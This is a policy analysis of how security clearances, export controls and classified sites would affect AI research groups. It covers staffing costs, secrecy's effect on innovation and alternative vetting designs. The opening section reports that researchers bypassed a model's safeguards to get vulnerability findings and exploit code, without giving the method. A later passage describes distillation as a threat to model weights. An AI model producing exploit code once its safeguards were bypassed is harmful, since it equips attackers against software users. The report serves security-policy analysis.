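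Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

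At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. NDTV, relaying a New York Times report, said the company had less than 90 minutes to act.

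Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers. It also stopped its foreign employees from using them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

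Accounts differ on who counted as foreign. Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national", but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that green card holders were exempt, which would match the usual definition of a foreign person in export law. If the report is right, the order was looser than the clearance rule, which also excludes green card holders.

NDTV reported that managers' explanations to staff changed several times over the following two weeks, and that one employee asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

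On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Since the letter did not mention Fable 5, Anthropic's foreign staff could apparently work with Mythos 5, the less protected model, while still needing a licence for Fable 5, which was designed for the public.

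Lutnick withdrew the controls, including those on deemed exports, on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to some future models and more joint research. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

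Anthropic's foreign staff had therefore gone 14 days without Mythos 5 and 18 days without Fable 5. The company has not said how many people this affected or how much work they lost. Albergotti (2026) says in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals and that all the major laboratories depend on foreign staff.

A planned classified program would avoid some of this disruption because each group would know who was eligible before the work began and would have no public users to check. But the exclusion would last for years instead of weeks. A group would also have to look for indirect access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that foreign employees may reach a restricted model through an internal tool or an automated agent that passes requests to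 it. A classified network would block that route, but a laboratory that relied on nationality limits alone would have to trace every connection.

Export controls do at least let a company apply for a licence for a named foreign researcher, although Just Security notes that the researcher must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Exceptions that let citizens of partner countries see some technology without a licence do not cover Chinese citizens.

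The episode also showed how quickly the rules can change. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had long advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. A foreign researcher choosing between job offers cannot rule out a later order that removes access to the work.

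It is unknown whether the order drove anyone away. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. That is plausible, but no published evidence shows that they left, and 18 days is too short for a fair test.

### What waiting costs

Citizens can join a classified project, but only after waiting for a clearance. ClearanceJobs reported an average wait of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 days for Secret. If an AI research group hires 20 people who each wait 243 days, it loses about 13.3 person-years of classified work.

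The real loss is smaller if the new employees do useful unclassified work in the meantime. The table is based on a cost to the group of $500,000 a year per employee, which is not high for a leading laboratory. It covers three cases, in which unclassified work is worth nothing, half as much, or four-fifths as much as the work the group hired them to do.

| Value of unclassified work | Person-years lost, Top Secret | Payroll cost | Person-years lost, Secret | Payroll cost |
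|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.3 | $6.7 million | 10.8 | $5.4 million |
| Half | 6.7 | $3.3 million | 5.4 | $2.7 million |
| Four-fifths | 2.7 | $1.3 million | 2.2 | $1.1 million |

The last row is realistic for a group with plenty of open research on similar problems. The first row is more realistic if the government has classified nearly everything the group does. The loss from waiting therefore depends heavily on how much the program classifies.

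If half of the 20 recruits received temporary clearances after 60 days, the gross loss would fall from 13.3 person-years to 8.3. A group could also request clearances before its recruits leave their old jobs, so that it paid them no salary during the wait. But a sought-after researcher would then have eight months to accept another offer.

These losses partly overlap with the wait for rooms and computers, so adding the two together would overstate the total. A newcomer that needs almost a year to get its cluster authorised loses little extra if its researchers' clearances arrive during that year.

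Payroll costs also leave out delays to the project. The average wait doesn't show the slow cases, and a team may be unable to start until all its specialists have arrived. If each of 20 people has a 10 percent chance of waiting more than a year, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them will. The team can plan around a missing programmer more easily than around the only person who knows how to prepare its training data.

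Better paperwork might save some time, but it is hard to say how much. When industry representatives asked DCSA in September how many clearance requests it returned for mistakes, officials said that the data probably existed but that they would first have to define what to count.

For 500 groups with 20 hires each, the gross loss would be about 6,700 person-years, or $3.3 billion in pay. If unclassified work recovered half of that, the cost would be almost $1.7 billion. These figures assume that 10,000 extra cases would not lengthen the queue, but they almost certainly would.

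The wait is also long for a field in which better methods have typically halved the computing power needed for a given result in eight months. A researcher hired for knowledge of the latest techniques would need to keep following the open literature while waiting to keep that knowledge current.

### What secrecy does to research

The best evidence on secrecy and innovation comes from patents. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders worked much like today's, but the government cancelled nearly all of them when the war ended.

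The economist Daniel Gross studied this episode in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). He compared companies' postwar patenting in technical fields that had many secrecy orders with their patenting in fields that had few. Companies moved their patenting away from the heavily restricted fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Gross also found that secrecy made inventions harder to commercialise and reduced later work that built on them, but the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

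A clear strength of the design is that the orders ended for so many inventions at once. Its main weakness for this question is that it measures patents, and a company that stopped patenting radar components may have kept inventing them without disclosing the results. Officials also chose which inventions to restrict, so the restricted fields may have differed from the others in ways that affected their later growth.

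A newer study, *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* by Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri, matched inventions subject to secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 with similar ones that stayed public. The secret inventions led to much less follow-on work, and the gap remained after the government lifted the orders. The effect is more likely to be real because two studies of different periods found it.

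Secrecy might harm AI methods more than it harmed these inventions, because researchers build on each other's methods within months and hiding one could delay a lot of later work. But the harm might be smaller, because the leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret. Classifying a method that is already a trade secret would do most of its harm inside the company, by keeping colleagues from each other's results.

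Good studies of that kind of compartmented work are hard to find, probably because outsiders can't observe it. The best-known evidence is the physicist Richard Feynman's recollection in *Los Alamos from Below*. Feynman supervised young soldiers who ran calculating machines for the atomic bomb project without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they finished nine in three months. The team had also gained experience and improved its methods, so the explanation may not account for all of the speedup. But the soldiers devised some of those improvements themselves, because they could now see what would help.

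Separation can also make teams repeat each other's work. If 20 groups each tested ideas without sharing results, and each chose ten at random from the same list of 100, they would run 200 experiments but test only about 88 different ideas on average. About 112 experiments would be repeats, and about 12 ideas would go untested. Some repetition is useful as a check, and a program office that could see every group's plans would prevent much of the rest. The office would also have to tell groups about failed experiments, which laboratories often don't record well even when nothing is secret.

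Dividing methods among groups is one of the better ways to limit what a thief can steal, but the more thoroughly a program does it, the fewer people can notice that two half-finished ideas belong together.

### Pay, publication and willingness to apply

AI researchers build their reputations by publishing, and classified results can't go into an ordinary journal or conference. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers. Employers that let researchers publish and follow their own scientific interests tended to offer lower pay. A classified laboratory couldn't offer the same freedom to publish, so it might have to pay more.

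The effect is likely to vary by employer. A researcher at a company that already forbids publication gives up little by accepting a clearance, but a doctoral student or junior professor could give up a career, since universities award degrees and permanent posts largely for published work. Many universities also don't allow classified research on campus. Some put it in separate institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, but that arrangement would suit a large program better than a team of one professor and five students.

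Researchers would find it harder to move to an uncleared employer, because they could not say much about their past work and might have trouble proving that a new idea owed nothing to it. Moving between cleared employers would be easier, because a current clearance can save months of waiting. That gives cleared staff more bargaining power, and in a program with hundreds of groups, the groups would bid against each other for the same people.

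Kraus reports pay packages above $100 million for top researchers, and says that Meta reportedly offered one a package potentially worth more than $1 billion over six years. Federal rules cap how much of any employee's pay a contractor can charge to many government contracts. The cap is above $600,000 a year, and agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. The cap would cover most staff's pay but not that of top researchers, so a company would have to pay the difference itself or get an exception.

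No reliable figure exists for the pay premium that cleared AI researchers would demand. A 20 percent premium would cost the 20-person group $2 million a year. If unclassified work recovers half of the value lost in waiting, the premium's cumulative cost would exceed the one-time cost of the Top Secret wait after about 20 months.

Some eligible people would not apply at any salary. They may dislike the personal questions or the lifelong secrecy agreement. Others object to military work, as the Google employees' letter in 2026 showed. But signing a letter is easier than resigning, and objectors are more visible than people who are content. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in 2019, and most were neutral or positive about working with the Defense Department. The survey is old, and it covered defense projects in general. Someone who would help with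 disaster relief might be less willing to spend five years on classified work in a windowless room.

A program could also attract researchers by offering problems, data and computing power unavailable outside it, and some would welcome the chance to protect the country or keep dangerous methods from spreading. Citizens who would otherwise have worked in open research might fill many of the posts, but that would shift part of the hiring problem to the laboratories they left.

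### The nuclear and defense precedents

Supporters can reply that the United States has done some of its most advanced research under strict secrecy. Its scientists built nuclear weapons, spy satellites and stealth aircraft that way, and the NSA has employed excellent mathematicians for decades. These cases show that first-rate research is possible under secrecy.

The most famous example, the atomic bomb project, did not follow today's rules, however. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Many of the project's other leading scientists were recent refugees, and a British team joined them. One member of that team, the German-born Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. So did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. The project gained enormously from its foreign scientists, and a rule that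 admitted only Americans would have stopped Fuchs but not Hall.

Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, also resisted the army's wish to keep the scientists there apart. He held regular meetings where they could discuss the whole problem. Los Alamos was isolated from the outside world but fairly open inside, which is a better model for AI research than many small groups that can't talk to each other.

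Competition for staff is a bigger difference. Wartime physicists had few better-paid alternatives, since no private company was building a rival bomb for profit, and many believed they were in a race with Nazi Germany. An AI researcher who dislikes the rules can move to a commercial laboratory, work on much the same problems and probably earn more. The government could remove that alternative only by restricting private research too, which it lacks the legal power to do.

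Secret programs have also depended on outsiders to make full use of their ideas. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented a form of encryption that lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. American academics discovered the same approach within a few years and published it, and their version became a foundation of online commerce. GCHQ got little use out of its short lead and kept its own work secret until 1997.

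The comparison with defense research holds best for AI work that only a government would do, such as training a model on secret sonar recordings. Commercial rivals don't have the data, the team can be small, and its members don't need to know every technique used to train the original model. The comparison is much weaker for general training methods, because thousands of people outside the program would be working on the same problems, including many researchers the citizenship rule had kept out.

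## Can the system be adapted, or a lighter one used, for many AI research groups?

A government AI program could protect its best models without clearing every group that works on it. It could clear a small core and leave most research open, or bring researchers to shared or government sites. It could also vet people according to what they can access, without giving them clearances. The choice mainly affects how many researchers the citizenship rule excludes and how many places hold the models.

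The times in the table are for groups new to classified work. They use average waits and assume nobody gets a temporary clearance.

| Design | What it protects | Whom it excludes | When work can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear every group | All the research the government classifies | Non-citizens in every group | About 14 months at the Secret level, two years or more for SCI |
| Clear a small core | The core's models and methods | Non-citizens in the core | At once for open groups, about 14 months for a Secret-level core |
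| Use shared or government sites | Whatever stays at the site | Non-citizens, and people who can't travel or move | About 14 months for a group at the Secret level, or 6 to 7 for a researcher whom a cleared host sponsors |
| Vet people by access | Whatever the company or the contract lists | People who fail the checks, and foreigners where export rules require it | Probably within weeks |

### Making it faster to clear every group

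Clearing everyone is the easiest design to explain, and several reforms might speed up the clearances. The most detailed ideas come from MITRE, which studied the NISP for the Defense Department between July and November 2025.

MITRE describes its findings as the experience of 6,734 companies, but it collected data from only 105 organisations. Seventy were contractors, and the rest were security service providers and industry councils that spoke for thousands of clients and members. Companies also have an interest in lighter rules, so the study is better evidence of where they have trouble than of which rules the government can safely drop.

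The study lists 74 problems and 155 recommended actions (Jeffrey Spinnanger of the Defense Department has put the number at more than 170). One familiar problem is that agencies often won't consider newcomers for classified work until they have a clearance. Another is that foreign ownership reviews and remedies commonly take 40 weeks or more, while DCSA's target for remedies is 45 days.

Contractors also complained that agencies decide too late what is secret. One received its classification guide six months after winning a contract and had to rebuild everything it had designed. A late guide could do more harm to an AI group. If the group had already trained a model on an ordinary cluster, it might have to treat every copy as a spill of classified information.

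MITRE concluded that these problems often arose because officials applied existing rules slowly or inconsistently, and rarely because of gaps in law or basic policy. An AI program could therefore avoid some of the delay without waiting for Congress, for example by finishing its classification guide and DD 254s before inviting bids.

Some recommendations would help newcomers, such as software that checks a clearance package for errors before a person reads it. Others would mostly help established contractors. MITRE wants trusted companies to certify their own additional sites, with an audit within two years, but a start-up has no track record to justify that trust. The most useful proposal for AI groups may be to add the manager responsible for classified computers to the officials who must be cleared before the company can be.

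Spinnanger told the March 2026 advisory committee meeting that the department planned to group the recommendations with its response to GAO rather than take them up one by one. GAO's deadlines run into 2027.

Industry has a more ambitious project called "NISP 2.0". Charles Sowell, an industry member of the committee, announced a review of the whole program in which AI would do much of the reading and experts would check the results. He expected recommendations in three and a half to four months, around July. They could range from small changes to an entirely new program, but would only be suggestions. The National Archives office that oversees the NISP had been collecting reform ideas for the president since at least May 2025, according to the National Archives' *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Public Meeting Report* (2025).

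Suggestions may take far longer to turn into rules than to write. In ISOO's transcript of the March meeting, Spinnanger recalled that the NISPOM rule came 27 years after the order that created the program. He argued that officials can do a lot under existing policies because they seldom forbid new approaches. Sowell replied that this works only while the people in charge think that way, so industry wants the flexibility written down.

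The Air Force pilot mentioned earlier cut SCI processing times by 60 to 80 percent, which shows that one step can go much faster. But those results come from one part of the Air Force, and the pilot covers only the wait after a person has been found eligible. Contractors can bill the government for that time even if the employee spends it, as Spinnanger put it, reading a newspaper.

Suppose a researcher waits 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and another 60 for SCI access. Cutting the SCI wait by 60 to 80 percent would save 36 to 48 days, or 12 to 16 percent of the total. That saving is well worth having, and Spinnanger was seeking money to expand the pilot. He thought such idle time might cost the whole department billions of dollars, but acknowledged that his estimate was rough.

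Faster processing would do nothing for the researchers whom the citizenship rule excludes.

### Clearing a small core

A program with a cleared core would classify a short list of things, such as the weights of its most capable models, a few training methods and the results of weapons-related tests. Only groups that needed those things would have to be cleared. The others could hire anyone, publish their work and use ordinary cloud computers.

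Ideas would then flow mostly from the open groups to the core. Researchers in the core could read every open paper and bring useful code into their rooms, but they could not tell an open group which of its ideas had worked on the best model. Even asking for a particular experiment might reveal something about the core's work. The core would get most of the benefit of openness, and the open groups would sometimes spend months on problems the core had already solved.

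The hardest part is drawing the boundary between the core and the open groups. An open group might find a cheaper way to train models that is more valuable than anything in the core, and its students and foreign colleagues would already know about it. The program could ask to review papers before publication, but many universities refuse such terms. A university that accepted them could also lose the export-control exemption for research it intends to publish.

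The boundary would also have to move as models improve. A model that is among the most capable this year may be ordinary in two years, and if old models stayed classified, the core would grow to include most of the program. Officials should therefore give each model an early declassification date instead of relying on the usual ten years.

The Defense Department's little-known Enhanced Security Program could help the core get outside advice. It lets officials discuss Secret information with experts when neither the experts nor their employers have a clearance. A program office could use it to ask a specialist at an open group one classified question without clearing the whole group.

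None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of the scheme. When they learned about it, they thought it was a good idea but of little use, because most of the work they had in mind was Top Secret. MITRE recommends extending the scheme to Top Secret work, though it estimates that an interim Top Secret clearance for such an expert takes about 180 days.

### Renting classified rooms and computers

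Small groups can avoid the cost of building their own classified site by sharing one. A provider owns the approved rooms and computers, and several organisations use them, an arrangement often called "classified infrastructure as a service". In Section 874 of the 2025 defense authorisation act, Congress told the Defense Department to run a pilot of this idea for small businesses, companies new to defense work and universities, covering Secret and Top Secret programs, according to GovWin IQ's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

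Congress had already backed shared commercial space in laws for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but there was little measurable progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposed such a pilot and argued that the department could set one up at no cost because a commercial market already existed. The department might still pay later through higher contract prices, as it does for contractors' own SCIFs.

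A group that uses a shared site still needs a facility clearance, though a non-possessing one is enough. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) stress this point about a related scheme in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*. The group's researchers also need personnel clearances.

The pilot's take-up is hard to judge. In March, Isaiah Rivers, who speaks for industry on the advisory committee, asked which organisations had joined and what they had achieved. Spinnanger answered that the department was working with military components that already had contracts for such services, and that some commercial providers were interested. He did not name the providers or say how many small firms or universities were using them.

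Computers have been the harder part of the problem. Allyson Renzella of DCSA told the same meeting that the agency had begun carrying out a plan for Secret-level access at shared sites. The equipment would store no data on the premises, and a single authorization would cover both existing networks and new cloud systems. That would suit a team reading documents or writing code. A team training a large model needs thousands of chips, so its terminal would have to connect to a classified data center.

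Such a data center is now easier to find. On 30 June 2026, Amazon Web Services announced that cleared contractors could for the first time run their own classified workloads directly in its Secret-level cloud, which the military uses, MeriTalk reported. A cloud provider can also replace chips for all its customers at once, so each AI group would avoid the repeated authorisations that its own upgrades might require. The group would still depend on the number of advanced AI chips in the provider's classified regions and need an approved place to log in from.

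In September, the Department of War (2026) announced the Secure Space Network, a plan to place about 50 mobile SCIFs at military bases and business support centers around the country. Burkhart and colleagues noted that it was not yet clear whether companies would have to pay for them. Fifty rooms could make a real difference to small suppliers that need somewhere to read a classified document, but a mobile SCIF is a poor place for researchers to work every day.

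Spinnanger estimated that classified infrastructure as a service would address upwards of 70 percent of the MITRE recommendations, at least in part. That looks high, because 30 of the 74 problems in the study concern clearances or foreign ownership, and renting classified space solves few of those. Another 11 concern how agencies buy things. Even if shared sites solved all 33 remaining problems, which concern safeguarding and cyber security, they would solve 45 percent of the total.

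A shared site also saves less time than it first appears to, because clearing researchers can take longer than building a cluster. In the earlier timeline, the start-up's own Secret-level cluster was ready by day 345, but its researchers were not cleared until day 418, so a shared site would not have let them start sooner. If they got temporary clearances in 60 days, they could start at the shared site on day 281, two months before their own cluster would be ready.

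Renting space would save more time when the work involves intelligence material. A group's researchers could have Top Secret clearances after about 17 months, but its own SCIF and computer would take 23 to 29 months. Renting would therefore save 6 to 12 months, not counting any wait for SCI access.

The quickest way into classified work is to clear individual researchers instead of their organisations. A national laboratory or another cleared host could take on a researcher as an employee or consultant and request the clearance. The wait would then average 197 days for a Secret clearance, and the researcher's university would not need a facility clearance. This works well for a professor who can spend the summer at the host's site, but much less well for a team that wants to stay together.

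The government may soon have better sites to offer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days to draw up a computing plan that should include high-security advanced AI facilities. It also ordered work on a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who could help when needed. Both depend on funding from Congress.

MITRE warned that providers of shared classified space might decide which companies succeed by giving the scarce space to the highest bidder. AI companies would often be the highest bidders, so a program that relied on commercial sites could push out the small suppliers that the pilot was meant to help. Rival laboratories on the same cluster would also want proof that they could not see each other's models.

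Officials do not always accept each other's approvals either. Only 43 percent of the contractors who answered MITRE's questionnaire said the Defense Intelligence Agency had applied its requirements similarly across their last few SCIF accreditations. MITRE wants every part of the Defense Department to accept any accredited SCIF, which is already the policy on paper.

### Checking people without clearing them

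Companies and universities already use technology control plans for research that falls under export controls. A plan lists the restricted items and the people who may use them, and sets out the locks, computer accounts and training that keep everyone else away. An AI laboratory could write a similar plan for its weights and methods, with stricter checks on people who could do more damage. The grades might look like this:

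| What the person can reach | Typical job | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Product designer | Identity and work history |
| Unreleased code and results | Most researchers | The same, plus references, outside jobs and financial interests |
| Full weights or the complete training method | A small technical team | The same, plus an interview about foreign contacts, a yearly review and a second person's approval for copying |

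The Canadian founder from the earlier example could hold any of these posts and see the results of her own method.

A graded plan also gives the company a reason to let fewer people copy the weights. If 200 people can copy them but only 15 need to, removing the other 185 people's access costs less than interviewing them and protects the model better.

Employment law limits what a private company can ask, and many of the leading laboratories are in California, where the law is strict. Employers there generally cannot look into an applicant's criminal record until they have made a conditional offer, and must then consider each case individually. They can use credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. State law also forbids them to discriminate by national origin.

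Federal law bars most employers from requiring US citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract calls for it. A laboratory therefore can't simply copy the clearance system's citizenship rule, and it would risk a lawsuit if it interviewed only its Chinese-born staff for security. Asking everyone with the same access the same questions is legally safer. It is probably better for security too, since a spy may also be US-born.

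Private checks also miss what only the government knows, such as an applicant's past contact with a foreign intelligence officer. The government may help with this under NSPM-11, which gave the defense, energy and intelligence authorities 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting.

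That wording doesn't require either side to vet anyone. Even a generous partnership would need rules on what the company may learn. If an agency warned a laboratory about an engineer but could not give its reasons, the laboratory would have to either ignore the warning or punish someone on evidence it had never seen. A contractor's employee who stands to lose a clearance gets written reasons and a hearing, but an engineer whom a private employer quietly moved to another project might get neither. Before vetting begins, the program should therefore guarantee some form of appeal.

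Section 117.22 of the NISPOM rule could offer another route. It lets the Department of Homeland Security clear companies that run critical infrastructure, even those without a classified contract, so that it can share classified information with them. The power dates from a 2015 executive order on sharing information about cyber threats. An AI developer might qualify, because the government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector.

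A laboratory with a few security-cleared staff could learn from the government which spies were targeting its models and how those spies operated. This would give the cleared staff access to government secrets, but it would not make the company's own research classified. It would support a private vetting plan but not replace it.

Someone also has to check that the company follows its plan. The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) suggests how large that task could become. CMMC covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information on their own networks. Companies can assess themselves at the lowest level, while the higher levels rely largely on outside assessors. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need an assessor's certificate.

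The department introduced the scheme in phases, starting with self-assessment, and suspended the next phase in 2026. In March, according to ISOO's transcript, nobody was tracking how many companies complied. Outside checks could still work for many firms, and an AI program with 20 or even 500 groups would need only a tiny fraction as many assessors. But a program that relied on outside certificates by a certain date could reach that date with unchecked groups and no assessors. It would do better to start with the few groups that hold the best models.

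The Army is testing a different approach for small firms with its N-CODE pilot, which gives them a ready-made secure cloud workspace that could help them meet most of the CMMC controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Unveils Cybersecurity Pilot Program for Small Businesses*. One shared system is easier to inspect thoroughly than hundreds of small ones. An AI program could similarly keep its weights in a single controlled service and let most researchers work with the models only through it.

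### Twenty groups, three with the best models

Suppose a program has 20 groups of 30 researchers each, and three of the groups handle the most capable models. If 26 to 46 percent of the researchers are not citizens, requiring clearances for everyone would exclude 156 to 276 of the 600, while requiring them only in the three groups would exclude 23 to 41.

The next table uses the earlier illustrative risks of theft, 2 percent a year for an uncleared site and 1 percent for a cleared one. It assumes that graded vetting without clearances would reduce the risk by half as much as clearing the site, to 1.5 percent. Nobody has measured any of these rates.

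| Design | Researchers excluded by citizenship | Sites with the weights | Yearly chance of losing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all 20 groups and give each a copy | 156 to 276 | 20 | 18% |
| Clear the three groups at their own sites | 23 to 41 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Move the three groups to one cleared site | 23 to 41 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Vet the three groups without clearances | None | 3 | 4.4% |

Three sites with no extra protection would have a 5.9 percent chance of losing the weights, a third of the risk for 20 cleared sites.

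The first row makes the clearance system look slightly worse than it is, because a program could clear all 20 groups and still give the weights to only three, which would lower the risk to 3 percent, as in the second row. Clearing all 20 would exclude another 133 to 235 researchers and, in return, protect the methods of the other 17 groups. That might be worthwhile if those groups were inventing secret ways to train models, but not if they were studying questions whose answers they meant to publish.

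The single cleared site looks best in the table, partly because the assumptions favour it. With three groups sharing one cluster, up to 90 people would have some access to it, and a spy would have an obvious target. If that raised the site's risk from 1 percent to 3 percent, its advantage over three separate cleared sites would disappear. The shared site would need tighter internal controls than any of the groups would have had alone.

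Classification would also cut the other 17 groups off from the best models. They could not send questions to a model on a classified network, so they would have to test their ideas on weaker ones. Under the fourth design, they could use the best models through a controlled service. The service would have to limit and monitor their queries, because a determined user who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation of it at low cost. This is known as distillation, and NSPM-11 lists it as a threat that the partnerships should address.

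A combination would save time. The 17 groups could start at once, with light checks on anyone who has access to unreleased work. The three groups could start within weeks under a graded plan while the government processed their clearances, then move to a shared classified site about 14 months later. To be sure it could classify their new models, the government would have to pay for them from the start.

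Under this plan, the 23 to 41 researchers who cannot get clearances would already know, by the time of the move, the methods the program was about to make secret, and some of them would probably be running the teams. The program should tell them before they join which parts of the work will become secret, and assign them to the parts that will stay open.
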